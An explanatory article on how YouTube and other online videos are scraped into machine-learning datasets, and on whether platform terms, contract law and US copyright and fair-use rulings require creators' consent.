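# Do creators have to consent before their online videos are used as machine-learning training data?

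## How do online videos become training data?

Computer models that recognise, search, describe or generate video learn from examples, usually clips of a few seconds paired with a sentence of text. A collection of these examples is called a training dataset. The largest datasets open to researchers hold tens or hundreds of millions of clips, and most of the footage comes from YouTube. Dataset builders gather it by scraping, which means collecting material from websites automatically. They mostly do not ask the creators, the people or companies that made the videos. Creators normally own the copyright in their videos, but they are not always the people who uploaded them.

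Whether a creator must consent to this use depends on the platform's terms, copyright law, the law on technical protection, and sometimes the dataset's terms. These rules apply to specific acts by specific people, so it helps to know first who copies what and when.

### From upload to model

Suppose a furniture restorer posts a ten-minute video on YouTube in which they paint an old chair and explain the process.

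A dataset builder first needs the videos' addresses, which can be collected in several ways. *HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019) took 23,611 practical tasks from WikiHow, a website of instructions, and searched YouTube for each one with "how to" in front, as in "how to paint furniture". From the top 200 results, it kept videos with English subtitles, at least 100 views, at least 100 words of speech and a length under 2,000 seconds. *Advancing High-Resolution Video-Language Representation with Large-Scale Video Transcriptions* (Xue, Hang and colleagues, 2021) started from popular channels such as BBC Earth and added videos from two older datasets, which gave a list of 14 million. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) extracted 4.7 billion candidate links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the 1.3 billion that led to YouTube, Vimeo or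 Dailymotion. A video on one of those sites would be included if any archived page linked to it. At this stage the builder has only addresses and has not copied any footage.

Then the builder downloads the file. This is the first time anyone in the chain copies the creator's work, and the copy normally includes all of it, picture and sound. Hochlehnert and colleagues used yt-dlp, a free program that fetches videos from YouTube and similar sites, and ran it on 2,000 virtual servers. They sent their requests through household internet connections (a residential proxy network) to keep their access reliable. They tried about 130 million video addresses and downloaded 80 million videos.

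Models learn best from short, coherent clips, so software next finds abrupt changes in the picture and cuts the video there. In *Panda-70M*, Chen, Chao and colleagues (2024) produced 70.8 million clips from 3.8 million videos this way, about nineteen per video, after rejoining neighbouring pieces with similar content. Each clip is another copy of part of the original. Some dataset builders also save still frames; Hochlehnert and colleagues extracted 300 million.

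Each clip also needs text. HowTo100M takes this text from the narration, using each subtitle line as the caption for the seconds in which the speaker says it. The captions are therefore the speaker's own words, and they often don't match what the clip shows. When Miech and colleagues checked 400 pairs by hand, the clip showed at least one object or action from the caption in only 51% of them. Later builders mostly generated captions with other models. Chen and colleagues ran eight captioning models on each clip, some of which were also given the video's title, description and subtitles, and then trained another model to pick the best caption. Captions, timestamps and similar labels are the dataset's annotations, which are what the builders add to the videos. The amount varies, and HowTo100M's builders added little more than the choice of where to cut.

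The builder may publish only a table. The Panda-70M project page (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2024) offers the full training list as a 2.73-gigabyte download and lists the size of the corresponding video as about 36 terabytes. Each row holds a video's web address, timestamps and a caption. This is a link-only dataset, which contains no video files, so anyone who wants the clips has to download them separately.

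A company that wants to train on the chair video first copies it again, using a program such as the one that Snap Research, the research arm of the company behind Snapchat, supplies with its list. Before training starts, the program downloads the videos at the listed addresses and cuts them at the timestamps. The search model of Miech and colleagues turns each clip and each caption into a row of 4,096 numbers, and training adjusts the model until a clip's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To train a video generator like the one that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation*, software adds random noise to clips and the model learns to predict that noise. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new video that fits a written request.

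Some datasets are built from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues took the 3.8 million videos for Panda-70M from HD-VILA-100M, a dataset that Xue and colleagues had built at Microsoft, rather than choosing them directly from YouTube. Hochlehnert and colleagues list three more datasets drawn from HD-VILA-100M (VidGen, VAST-27M and Koala-36M) and another, OpenVid-1M, drawn partly from Panda-70M. A video in OpenVid-1M may therefore have already passed through two other datasets.

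### Four datasets, and a much larger fifth

Four datasets come up repeatedly in the research and the reporting on it. The figures below come from the dataset builders' papers, except the hours for HD-VG-130M, which come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Dataset | Makers | Date | Source videos | Clips | Hours | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | École Normale Supérieure, Inria and the Czech Technical University | June 2019 | 1.22 million | 136 million | 134,472 | "Dataset, code and models"; form of the video not specified |
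| HD-VILA-100M | Microsoft Research Asia | Paper November 2021, conference 2022 | 3.3 million | 103 million | 371,500 | Apparently links and text |
| HD-VG-130M | Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia | Paper May 2023, data January 2024 | No figure | 130 million | 181,000 | Apparently links, with instructions for downloading and cutting |
| Panda-70M | Snap, University of California, Merced, and University of Trento | February 2024 | 3.8 million | 70.8 million | 166,800 | Links, timestamps and captions |

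Sources disagree on the date of HD-VILA-100M, apparently because the paper went online in November 2021 and the conference version followed in 2022. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both give 2022 in their comparisons. Xue and colleagues write that the dataset, model and code "are released", but researchers often revise such papers after posting them, so the sentence does not establish when the data became available. Meta used the dataset for a video generator it released in 2022, so it was in circulation by then.

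Xue and colleagues count 3.3 million source videos in HD-VILA-100M, but Chen and colleagues say they collected 3.8 million from it. The two figures can't both be right if the teams were counting the same thing. The discrepancy matters little, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Adding up the table's rows would be a worse mistake, because Panda-70M is the same footage as HD-VILA-100M, cut differently.

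The best evidence, though indirect, suggests that Microsoft's researchers released their datasets without the videos. TempoFunk's *hdvila-100M*, a copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, is a single 21.6-gigabyte text file. If the videos took up space at the same rate as Panda-70M's, they would fill roughly 80 terabytes. For HD-VG-130M, *Dataset Download and Management*, a set of instructions for preparing training data, mentions a guide to downloading and cutting the videos, which would be unnecessary if the dataset included the files.

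Wang and colleagues also made a cleaner subset of HD-VG-130M, with 40 million clips, for training video generators. Models trained on clips with channel names or subtitles learn to put stray lettering into their output, so the team ran a text detector along the edges of the picture and dropped every clip in which it found text, 37.33% of the total. Clips that show the channel's name in the corner of the frame are therefore less likely to be in the subset, though the filter has nothing to do with the creator's wishes.

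LAION-BVD is much larger than all four. LAION, a group that publishes open datasets, released it in August 2026 with several German universities and institutes. Its 80 million downloaded videos total 13.5 million hours, about eighteen times the length of the largest earlier dataset its makers compared it with, and 97.1% of them come from YouTube. Anyone can get its 1.3 billion links, and research institutions that accept the terms of use can also download the video files.

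### Whose permission, and what kind

Creators automatically keep the copyright in original videos they upload to YouTube (Nieman Lab, 2025), so they are the obvious people to ask for consent. But the links in a dataset lead to uploads, and the uploader may not be the creator. Miech and colleagues warn that HowTo100M can contain several copies of the same video because people re-upload videos, sometimes after editing them. If someone other than the creator uploaded a copy, a dataset builder who wrote to the channel's owner would be asking the wrong person.

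A video can also contain other people's work. If a song plays while the restorer paints, the rights in it probably belong to a songwriter and a record company. Music makes up 13% of LAION-BVD by YouTube's categories, and Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатное топливо для нейросетей*, describes the mass downloading of songs by Radiohead and Lady Gaga in breach of YouTube's rules. Videos can include borrowed footage too. Sam Seder, who hosts the political talk show *The Majority Report*, told Nieman Lab that other YouTubers often use clips from the show and add commentary, and Seder is somewhat comfortable with that. Such a reaction video has at least two creators with an interest in how it is used.

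The people on screen usually own no part of the video, but they also have an interest in privacy, or in control over their face and voice. "People & Blogs" is the largest category in LAION-BVD, at 22%. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst see a privacy risk in training on YouTube's archive, in an article Telecom Live reposted as *AI companies train language models on YouTube's archive*. *Nvidia accused of scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of videos per day*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes internal messages in which Ming-Yu Liu, an Nvidia research executive, looks forward to getting "a lot of high-quality face videos" from one source.

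The platform controls access to the videos, though it does not own them. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has said that its terms of service forbid other companies from downloading videos for training. YouTube itself has used some of the videos it hosts to train models for its parent company, Google.

People mean different things by "permission" in these disputes. Legal permission is a licence, or some other consent with legal effect, from a person entitled to give it. Someone can give it without noticing. Ferra.ru reports in *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026) that independent musicians sued Google over the training of its music model Lyria 3. Google replied that the musicians could not prove it had used their songs, and that YouTube's terms would have allowed it to use them anyway. If Google is right about the terms, those musicians gave legal permission without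 being asked about training.

Under an opt-in, use is allowed only if the creator has agreed to it beforehand. The partnership that Vox Media, the publisher of *The Verge*, signed with OpenAI in May 2024 is roughly of this type, made by a company with the staff to negotiate it. An opt-out allows use unless the creator has objected. Chen and colleagues run one for Panda-70M and promise to remove video samples from the dataset on request by email. The restorer would first have to discover that the chair video is on the list, and removing it would not affect the copies that other people had already made.

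Making a video public lets anyone watch it but doesn't show whether its creator agrees to copying. Dataset builders nonetheless tend to treat public availability as enough. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that the bottleneck for large video datasets is computing, storage and engineering rather than the supply of videos, "since billions are publicly accessible on the web". Apple has made a related argument in court, asking a judge to dismiss a creators' lawsuit on the ground that the videos were never locked down, as Chawake (2026) reports in *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*. That argument concerns technical protection, so the court could accept or reject it without deciding whether the creators agreed to training.

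### How much unasked use there has been

No register records which videos a company has trained on. The known figures come from leaks, dataset builders' papers and journalists who analyzed the datasets, and they are counts of different things.

In August 2024 the technology site 404 Media published *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, which is based on internal emails, chat messages and documents about an Nvidia video model code-named Cosmos. According to Tom's Hardware, an email from May 2024 shows that the team had compiled 38.5 million video URLs, which is not the number of videos it downloaded. According to the leaked documents, Nvidia had downloaded 100,000 videos by March, about a month into the project, and the later total must have been far higher given the daily rate in the headline. PetaPixel's *Nvidia Used Videos From Netflix and YouTube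 to Build AI Model* (2024) adds that Nvidia trained on HD-VG-130M, a dataset its makers offer for academic use only. The article describes the dataset as 130 million videos, but it contains 130 million clips. When employees raised legal doubts, managers told them they had clearance from the highest levels of the company. Nvidia maintained that it complied fully with copyright law.

*The Atlantic* published the broadest count in September 2025, after its reporter Alex Reisner went through more than a dozen video datasets. Dataset builders tend to strip out titles and names, so Reisner extracted the video identifiers and looked each one up on YouTube, according to Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025). No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI* reports that he found over 15.8 million videos from more than 2 million channels. The average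 is fewer than eight videos per channel, but Nieman Lab, using the same database, found more than 88,000 from Fox News channels and over 15,000 from *The David Pakman Show*, an independent political programme.

This method shows that a video is in a dataset, but not that a company trained on it. Companies could have left particular videos out, according to a note from *The Atlantic* quoted in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI*. Some companies can still be firmly linked to a dataset. Meta, Tencent, ByteDance and Snap are known to have used HD-VILA-100M because their employees named it in research papers. For the video company Runway, the evidence is a leaked spreadsheet, obtained by 404 Media, that lists YouTube channels as sources for its Gen-3 model. Models can also be trained on a video's words alone. *Wired* had earlier reported, as Nieman Lab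 mentions, that subtitles from Pakman's videos were used to train language models.

Other figures are rougher. Fortune (2024), citing the *New York Times*, put OpenAI's scraping of YouTube at more than a million hours. Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer* describes a later leak involving over two million music clips. One of the newest figures, LAION-BVD's 80 million videos, is also the firmest, because the people who downloaded the videos published it themselves. This single research project's total is five times *The Atlantic*'s.

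Some creators have said that they did not agree to this use of their videos. David Pakman told Nieman Lab that he had never received a request, and the *New York Times* said that it had not authorised any third party to train on its YouTube videos. Creators also sued Nvidia in 2024 and later Apple, and their claim against Apple may now proceed, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). The clearest evidence is in the papers that describe the datasets. The builders report selecting videos by subtitles, resolution, length, views and topic, and none of their rules concerns the creator's agreement. In a passage on social impact in their supplementary material, Xue and colleagues discuss computing costs, bias and the malicious use of generated images, but do not mention the people who made the 3.3 million videos.

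## What do platform terms allow, and whom do they bind?

The furniture restorer gave some permissions when they opened a YouTube channel. Anyone who uploads to YouTube accepts its terms of service, a contract with Google that covers what YouTube may do with the videos and what other people may not do with them. Google cites this contract to argue that creators have already agreed to training, while creators cite it to argue that scrapers were not allowed to download the videos.

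### What a creator grants by uploading

YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) require creators to give YouTube a worldwide, free, non-exclusive licence to their videos, so they can still license the videos to others. YouTube may copy and distribute the videos, make new works from them and pass these rights on. The licence covers uses "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business". "YouTube" here means Google LLC, and the Affiliates are the other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group. The clause gives promoting and redistributing the service as examples of permitted purposes but does not mention machine learning.

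A creator can delete a video, but YouTube's licence continues for a "commercially reasonable period", which the terms do not define. After that, YouTube may keep a copy on its servers but may not show or distribute it. The clause does not address models that Google trained while the licence was in force.

Other users get a much narrower licence. They may access the video through YouTube and use it only as YouTube's features allow, such as by playing it or embedding it in another web page. The licence gives them no right to use the video independently of YouTube. A dataset builder who downloads the chair video with yt-dlp therefore doesn't have the restorer's permission under YouTube's standard terms, though copyright law may allow some uses without it.

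The restorer could choose to give more permission by publishing a video under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which YouTube offers. This standard public licence lets anyone copy and adapt the work, even commercially, if they credit its maker. A dataset builder can rely on it without writing to anyone, but only if the uploader had the right to grant it. If someone else re-uploads the restorer's video and ticks the Creative Commons box, the restorer hasn't agreed to anything. Giving credit is also awkward, because a dataset can list its sources but a trained model doesn't normally name the makers of its training videos. The licence comes from the creator, so it doesn't determine whether YouTube allows the download.

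### What YouTube forbids

YouTube's terms prohibit users from copying or downloading videos unless the service offers a way to do so, or YouTube and, "if applicable", the rights holders have agreed in writing. Users also may not access the service with automated tools such as robots or scrapers, unless they have YouTube's written permission or are public search engines that follow YouTube's robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may fetch. That file also matters under Section 1201, the US law on bypassing technical protection. The terms also prohibit users from getting around features that restrict copying, and from collecting information that could identify a person, such as usernames or faces, unless that person permits it or one of the exceptions for automated access applies.

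The usual way of building a video dataset breaks these rules in several ways. A team that runs a download program on thousands of servers is using automated means and copying videos outside the service. If it sends its requests through household internet connections, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for LAION-BVD, YouTube will also find it harder to notice and block the downloads. The terms contain no exception for academic research.

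YouTube's two main bans cover downloading and automated access. Downloading may need the agreement of both YouTube and the rights holder, but YouTube can approve automated access by itself. Some of a creator's protection therefore depends on what YouTube decides.

Other platforms have different terms. X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms in November 2024 so that users expressly license their posts, including videos, for training its AI models. TikTok's US terms of November 2023 did not expressly license videos for AI training, but their general licence was broader than YouTube's. It was perpetual and irrevocable, and it let TikTok authorise other users and third parties to download and adapt the videos. Vimeo, which earns most of its money from video makers' subscriptions, announced in 2024 that it would not allow anyone to train generative models on hosted videos without the creator's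 explicit consent.

All three have also forbidden outsiders to scrape, so they differ mainly in what the platform itself may do. A promise like Vimeo's is useful, but a company can change its policy, and the promise binds only Vimeo, not the people who scrape it. The 1.3 billion links in LAION-BVD include links to Vimeo videos.

### Letting other companies train

In December 2024 YouTube added a setting that lets creators agree to training by companies other than Google. YouTube's help page, *Your content & third-party training*, explains that the setting is off by default. Creators who turn it on can allow particular companies or all of them. The list had seventeen companies at launch, according to The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train*, including Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It also included Apple, ByteDance, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of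 which YouTube creators have sued over their videos.

Only public videos that follow YouTube's guidelines are eligible. If YouTube has identified other rights holders through Content ID, its system for matching uploads against works that rights holders have registered, they must agree as well as the creator. For example, if a record company has claimed the song in the restorer's video, YouTube will not share the video with Adobe unless both the restorer and the record company agree.

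According to YouTube's *Allow third-party training*, the choice also covers every eligible video on a creator's channel, and for a rights holder with Content ID access, every video they have claimed. A musician who wants to license old tutorials but not new songs can do that with this setting only if the two are on different channels.

YouTube does not arrange payment for creators who let third-party companies train on their videos, and a company may never use the videos. Once a company has them, YouTube says it cannot control what the company does. A creator who picks "all third-party companies" also agrees to companies that are not yet on the list. Creators can switch the setting off at any time, but the change may take up to seven days to appear in the public record, and it can't remove a video's influence from a finished model.

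YouTube publishes each video's training permissions through its Data API, an interface that other programs can query. This is probably the most useful part of the permission system for dataset builders, because a builder with a list of video identifiers could check which creators had agreed before downloading anything. But creators grant permission to companies building AI models, and those limits would be hard to respect in a public dataset. A creator who allowed only Adobe, for example, has not agreed to a collection that anyone can use.

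Google does not need the creator to turn on the setting, which concerns third parties. For its own models, Google relies on the licence that every uploader has already given. Under the terms, a creator who objects can only keep the video off YouTube, or delete it and wait for the licence to lapse.

### Does the upload licence cover Google's own training?

Eleven plaintiffs from the independent music scene are testing that reading in their suit over Lyria 3. Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* reports that they sued in March 2026, a few weeks after Google added the model to the Gemini app, where users can generate 30-second tracks with vocals and lyrics. Sam Kogon is the first named plaintiff.

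On 8 June Google (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case, with the upload licence as its first argument. Google argues that the musicians accepted YouTube's terms when they made their songs available there, and that those terms license Google and its affiliates to copy uploaded songs and make derivative works from them in connection with their business. It says Lyria is part of that business, and that a copyright owner can't sue a licensee for doing what the licence permits. Google notes that the 2008 and 2012 versions of the terms had nearly the same wording, so it does not matter much when a musician signed up. Google does not concede that it used these songs, and says the only basis for the accusation is that they were on YouTube while it was developing Lyria.

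The musicians responded on 29 June that the terms permit use "in connection with the service", not the copying of music catalogues to train and sell a competing generator, according to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026). This reading is incomplete, because the clause also covers the business of YouTube and its affiliates, and running an AI product is business in any ordinary sense.

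The stronger version of their argument is about intent, since no musician who uploaded a song in 2008 was thinking of a machine that writes songs. US courts have been inconsistent about whether old licences cover new technology. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), a federal appeals court in California held that a licence to show a film on television did not extend to videocassettes, which barely existed when the parties signed. Ten years later, in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney*, an appeals court in New York held that a 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's music in a film did cover the film's release on video, because the words were broad enough and the composer could have asked for an exception. YouTube's clause is very broad, which favours Google. But Google wrote it, uploaders could not negotiate it, and courts tend to read an ambiguous standard contract against its drafter. Either side can cite X's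 decision to name AI training in its terms. It may show that a platform wanting this permission can easily ask for it, or that X was only spelling out what general words already covered.

Google cites two rulings, from 2020 and 2022, in which judges dismissed claims against Google or YouTube because of the terms. Neither concerned training a model, so they don't settle whether the terms allow it. Mark Lezama, a partner at the law firm Knobbe Martens, told the *Los Angeles Times* that creators could argue in court that the terms do not license AI training, and that there was "room to argue on both sides", which seems right.

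Whether the uploader had authority to license a work may matter more than the wording of the terms. The musicians say that they did not upload the works themselves and had no power to bind every owner of the rights in them. This is plausible for recorded music, which often reaches YouTube through a distributor or label. The terms require uploaders to have the necessary permissions, but an uploader who lacks the rights cannot pass them to Google by agreeing to the terms. The same applies when a stranger re-uploads a video. If Google trained on a stranger's copy of the chair video, the restorer's own licence would have to cover that copy too, and a restorer who had never used YouTube would not have given a licence.

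Google also accepts that the upload licence does not satisfy an Illinois law on biometric information, which requires a separate written release before a company collects a person's voiceprint. It argues that the plaintiffs' claim under that law fails for other reasons. The release requirement matters a lot for people who appear or speak in somebody else's video, because they did not accept the upload terms for that video.

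*Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), a running list of suits against AI companies on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, still included the case at the end of August, before Judge Sunil Harjani in Chicago. No decision on Google's motion to dismiss has been found since. The judge may not interpret the licence soon, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case normally looks only at the complaint. Google says the judge can read the terms now because the complaint refers to them so often. The musicians reply that a declaration from Google's lawyer doesn't prove who accepted which terms.

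Even a ruling for the musicians would not make it easy for creators to sue Google together. In February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee considered whether the court could sensibly group the plaintiffs into classes in another training case, brought by authors and visual artists. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that the hearing centred on the licences Google already holds across its many services. If only some members of a class have licensed their work to Google, the court can't give the same answer for all of them.

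### Who can enforce the ban on scraping?

When a company other than Google downloads the chair video, the upload licence gives it no defence. YouTube's terms clearly ban the download, but that ban is part of an agreement between YouTube and the scraper. The restorer is not a party to that agreement, and no clause in the terms lets one user enforce them against another.

California law, which governs YouTube's terms, lets outsiders enforce some contracts made for their benefit. Under the state supreme court's decision in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an outsider can sue only if they would benefit from the contract, if providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and if allowing the suit fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Creators benefit from a ban on downloading. They can also quote YouTube's help page, which presents the ban as part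 of keeping creators in control of their content and says that creators who don't want outside companies to train on their videos don't need to do anything.

On balance, YouTube's terms suggest that it made the rule against automated access to protect its service and means to enforce the rule itself. It can allow such access without consulting creators, it can change the rules, and it keeps the right to act later if it doesn't act now. A creator also cannot easily force YouTube to enforce the rule. The terms exclude liability for unauthorised access to the service, as far as the law permits, and cap any claim against YouTube at $500 or the revenue it paid the creator over the previous year, whichever is greater.

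YouTube itself could sue a scraper for breaching its terms, but it would have to show that the terms bound the scraper. Whether they do can depend heavily on their wording, as in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024). Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, alleging that it had scraped Facebook and Instagram in breach of their terms. Judge Edward Chen of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. He found that Meta's terms governed account holders' use of its services and did not prohibit collecting public pages while logged out. Meta had not shown that Bright Data collected anything from behind the login. Meta dropped the rest of the case soon afterwards.

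YouTube's terms cover "use of the Service", acknowledge that people can browse without an account, and provide that someone whose account YouTube has closed remains bound when watching without one. A scraper that never logs in could still argue that it never agreed to them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms that were only linked at the foot of the page, because nothing showed that the shopper knew of them or had been prompted to look. That defence would be much harder for a company whose engineers have discussed YouTube's rules in writing.

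### How copyright law can displace the other claims

Even if the scraper agreed to the terms, the US Copyright Act can block claims by both YouTube and creators. It overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name, which lawyers call preemption. Contract and unjust enrichment claims both arise under state law, so they can be preempted. Under the usual test, as Google sets it out in its Lyria brief, a court asks whether the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers, and whether the right asserted is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting. A claim survives only if it targets a different kind of conduct. An extra element doesn't save the claim unless it changes the claim's character.

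An unjust-enrichment claim over training data fits badly with this test. The creator says that a company profited from their videos without paying, but the company profited by copying the videos, and copyright law decides whether it may copy them. Google also argues that unjust enrichment is not an independent ground for suing in Illinois.

It is harder to decide whether copyright law displaces a contract claim, because a contract claim depends on a promise and copyright infringement does not. Some courts have found that difference enough to let the contract claim survive. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. In 2022 an appeals court in New York took the opposite view of a website's terms, after the lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying its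 transcriptions. Genius did not own the songs, and the court held that its complaint was essentially about copying, so copyright law displaced it.

Judge William Alsup, of the same court as Judge Chen, applied similar reasoning to social media in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. X accused Bright Data of scraping posts and selling them in breach of its terms. Judge Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024. X's claims about access to its systems failed because it had not plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed them, and federal copyright law barred its claims about the copying and sale of posts. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence. Judge Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to decide who may copy the posts, it would gain something close to ownership. It could then stop copying that the users would welcome, or that the law allows as fair use, the US defence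 that permits some copying without permission.

Like X, YouTube has a non-exclusive licence to videos that belong to others. If other judges follow Judge Alsup, YouTube will find it hard to enforce its ban on downloading as a contract term, although a claim that scrapers had overloaded its servers might succeed. Google cites the ruling in its defence against the musicians to argue that their state-law claims are displaced, even though the same argument weakens YouTube's ability to protect videos from scrapers.

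The ruling is one trial judge's view, and scraping suits without copyright claims have continued. Reddit brought one against the AI company Anthropic, which tried to move it to federal court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated master chart of copyright dmca and other claims* (2026) records that the attempt failed. Google tried the same in a case brought by David Greene, arguing that federal law displaced his state-law claims, but by the end of August that case had also returned to state court. These decisions settle only which court hears each case. The defendants can still argue preemption before the state judges, so the defence is not automatic but could still succeed.

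### How the case against Nvidia ended

David Millette, who makes YouTube videos, was the first creator to sue Nvidia, and he ran into these problems almost at once. He filed a proposed class action on 14 August 2024, days after the leak about Nvidia's video project. 404 Media reported that he accused Nvidia of unjust enrichment and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law by using videos without their creators' permission. He did not claim copyright infringement.

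Creators likely claim unjust enrichment because it doesn't require copyright registration, so a claim can include thousands of creators who have none. The owner of a US work must register the copyright before suing for infringement, and the US Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that a pending application is not enough. Few people register every video they post. In the Lyria case, Google has used this rule against Michael Mell and the members of Directrix, whose registrations were missing when they sued. However, preemption is likely to defeat unjust enrichment claims.

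No court decided whether it would have done so here. Nvidia moved to dismiss, Millette's side amended the complaint, and Nvidia moved to dismiss again. The plaintiffs then dropped the case voluntarily in spring 2025, according to Law360's list of filings, *Attached Documents*. In their parallel suits against Google and OpenAI, they chose not to oppose the dismissal of their claims under California and Massachusetts law, and a federal judge in California dismissed those claims, according to Law360's *Google, OpenAI Can Toss State Law Claims In IP Row*. The order carries little weight as precedent because it was unopposed, but the plaintiffs' choice suggests their lawyers doubted the claims would succeed. By December 2025 the suit against Google had also ended in a voluntary dismissal, and only the one against OpenAI remained on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v.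 AI companies in United States* (2025).

Creators have had more success with federal claims about technical protection, which do not depend on the contract. In October 2026, a judge let YouTubers pursue such claims against ByteDance, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

### Contracts in Europe

European law gives platforms more room to rely on their terms. The leading case is *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in January 2015. PR Aviation took flight data from Ryanair's site for its price-comparison website. Anyone searching Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. PR Aviation argued that EU database law guarantees lawful users certain freedoms that no contract can remove. The Court held that those guarantees apply only to databases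 that the same law protects. If neither copyright nor the EU's special database right covers a collection, its owner may restrict use by contract, subject to national law.

The result is odd, since the owner of an unprotected database can impose stricter terms than the owner of a protected one. EU database law would therefore not protect a scraper that had accepted YouTube's terms, unless YouTube's collection is a protected database. In that case, a lawful user could still extract insubstantial parts of it, but this is little help to someone taking millions of videos. The terms bind a scraper only if it has agreed to them, as PR Aviation did by ticking the box, and the creator is not a party to that agreement in either the EU or California.

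YouTube's contract for users in the European Economic Area also gives Google narrower rights. It has limited the upload licence to operating, promoting and improving the service, without the reference to the business of its affiliates. Google could argue that a video generator built into YouTube improves the service, but that would be harder to argue for a music generator in the Gemini app. A European musician may therefore have a better answer to the licence argument than Kogon does. Under EU copyright law, a ban on scraping in a platform's terms may also count as a reservation of rights, the formal objection that takes a work out of one of the exceptions for text and data mining.

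## Is training on videos without permission lawful under US copyright law?

No US court appears to have decided this question for video. Judges have ruled on fair use in three training cases. Two trial judges found that using books to train a language model was fair use, and an appeals court found that using legal summaries to train a search tool was not. The wider question of whether AI training is fair use was still open in early November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

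Suppose a golf teacher films a fifteen-minute lesson and posts it on YouTube. A company other than Google downloads it, without a licence from the teacher, to train a text-to-video model. The model's users can request clips such as "a golfer plays out of a bunker at sunset".

### Why the company needs a defence

The US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work. The company reproduces the lesson when it downloads it, and again when it cuts and copies it for training. This gives the teacher a prima facie case, which succeeds unless the company has a defense. The teacher doesn't have to show that the model's output resembles the lesson.

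Copyright protects the way the teacher filmed, scripted and explained the lesson, but not the golf technique in it. An employee of the company could watch the lesson, write down the advice and use it freely. Companies often argue that a model learns only unprotected material of this kind, such as how a body moves in a swing. Even if that is right, the company copied the whole file to get that material, so it still needs a defence for the copying.

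The usual defense is fair use, which the defendant has to prove. A court weighs four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value.

### Three rulings and a government report

The federal court in San Francisco issued two of the rulings in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes the language model Claude. It had bought and scanned millions of print books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but he rejected that defense for the permanent library of pirated copies (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025).

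Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the approval to July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The benchmark claim is misleading because the payment was for the pirated library, and Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its model Llama. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of their work highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. Meta won because they had no useful evidence of it. The judge stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen people, and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

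The third case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, is the only one to have reached an appeals court. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points in a judgment. Ross, a startup, wanted to build a rival service. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments, and took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a three-judge panel that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. The ruling, of 29 September 2026, binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in California, New York and Massachusetts, where much of the AI litigation is, don't have to follow it.

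The judges came to these views on the four factors:

| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For the company | For the company | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | For, as the authors lacked evidence | Against |

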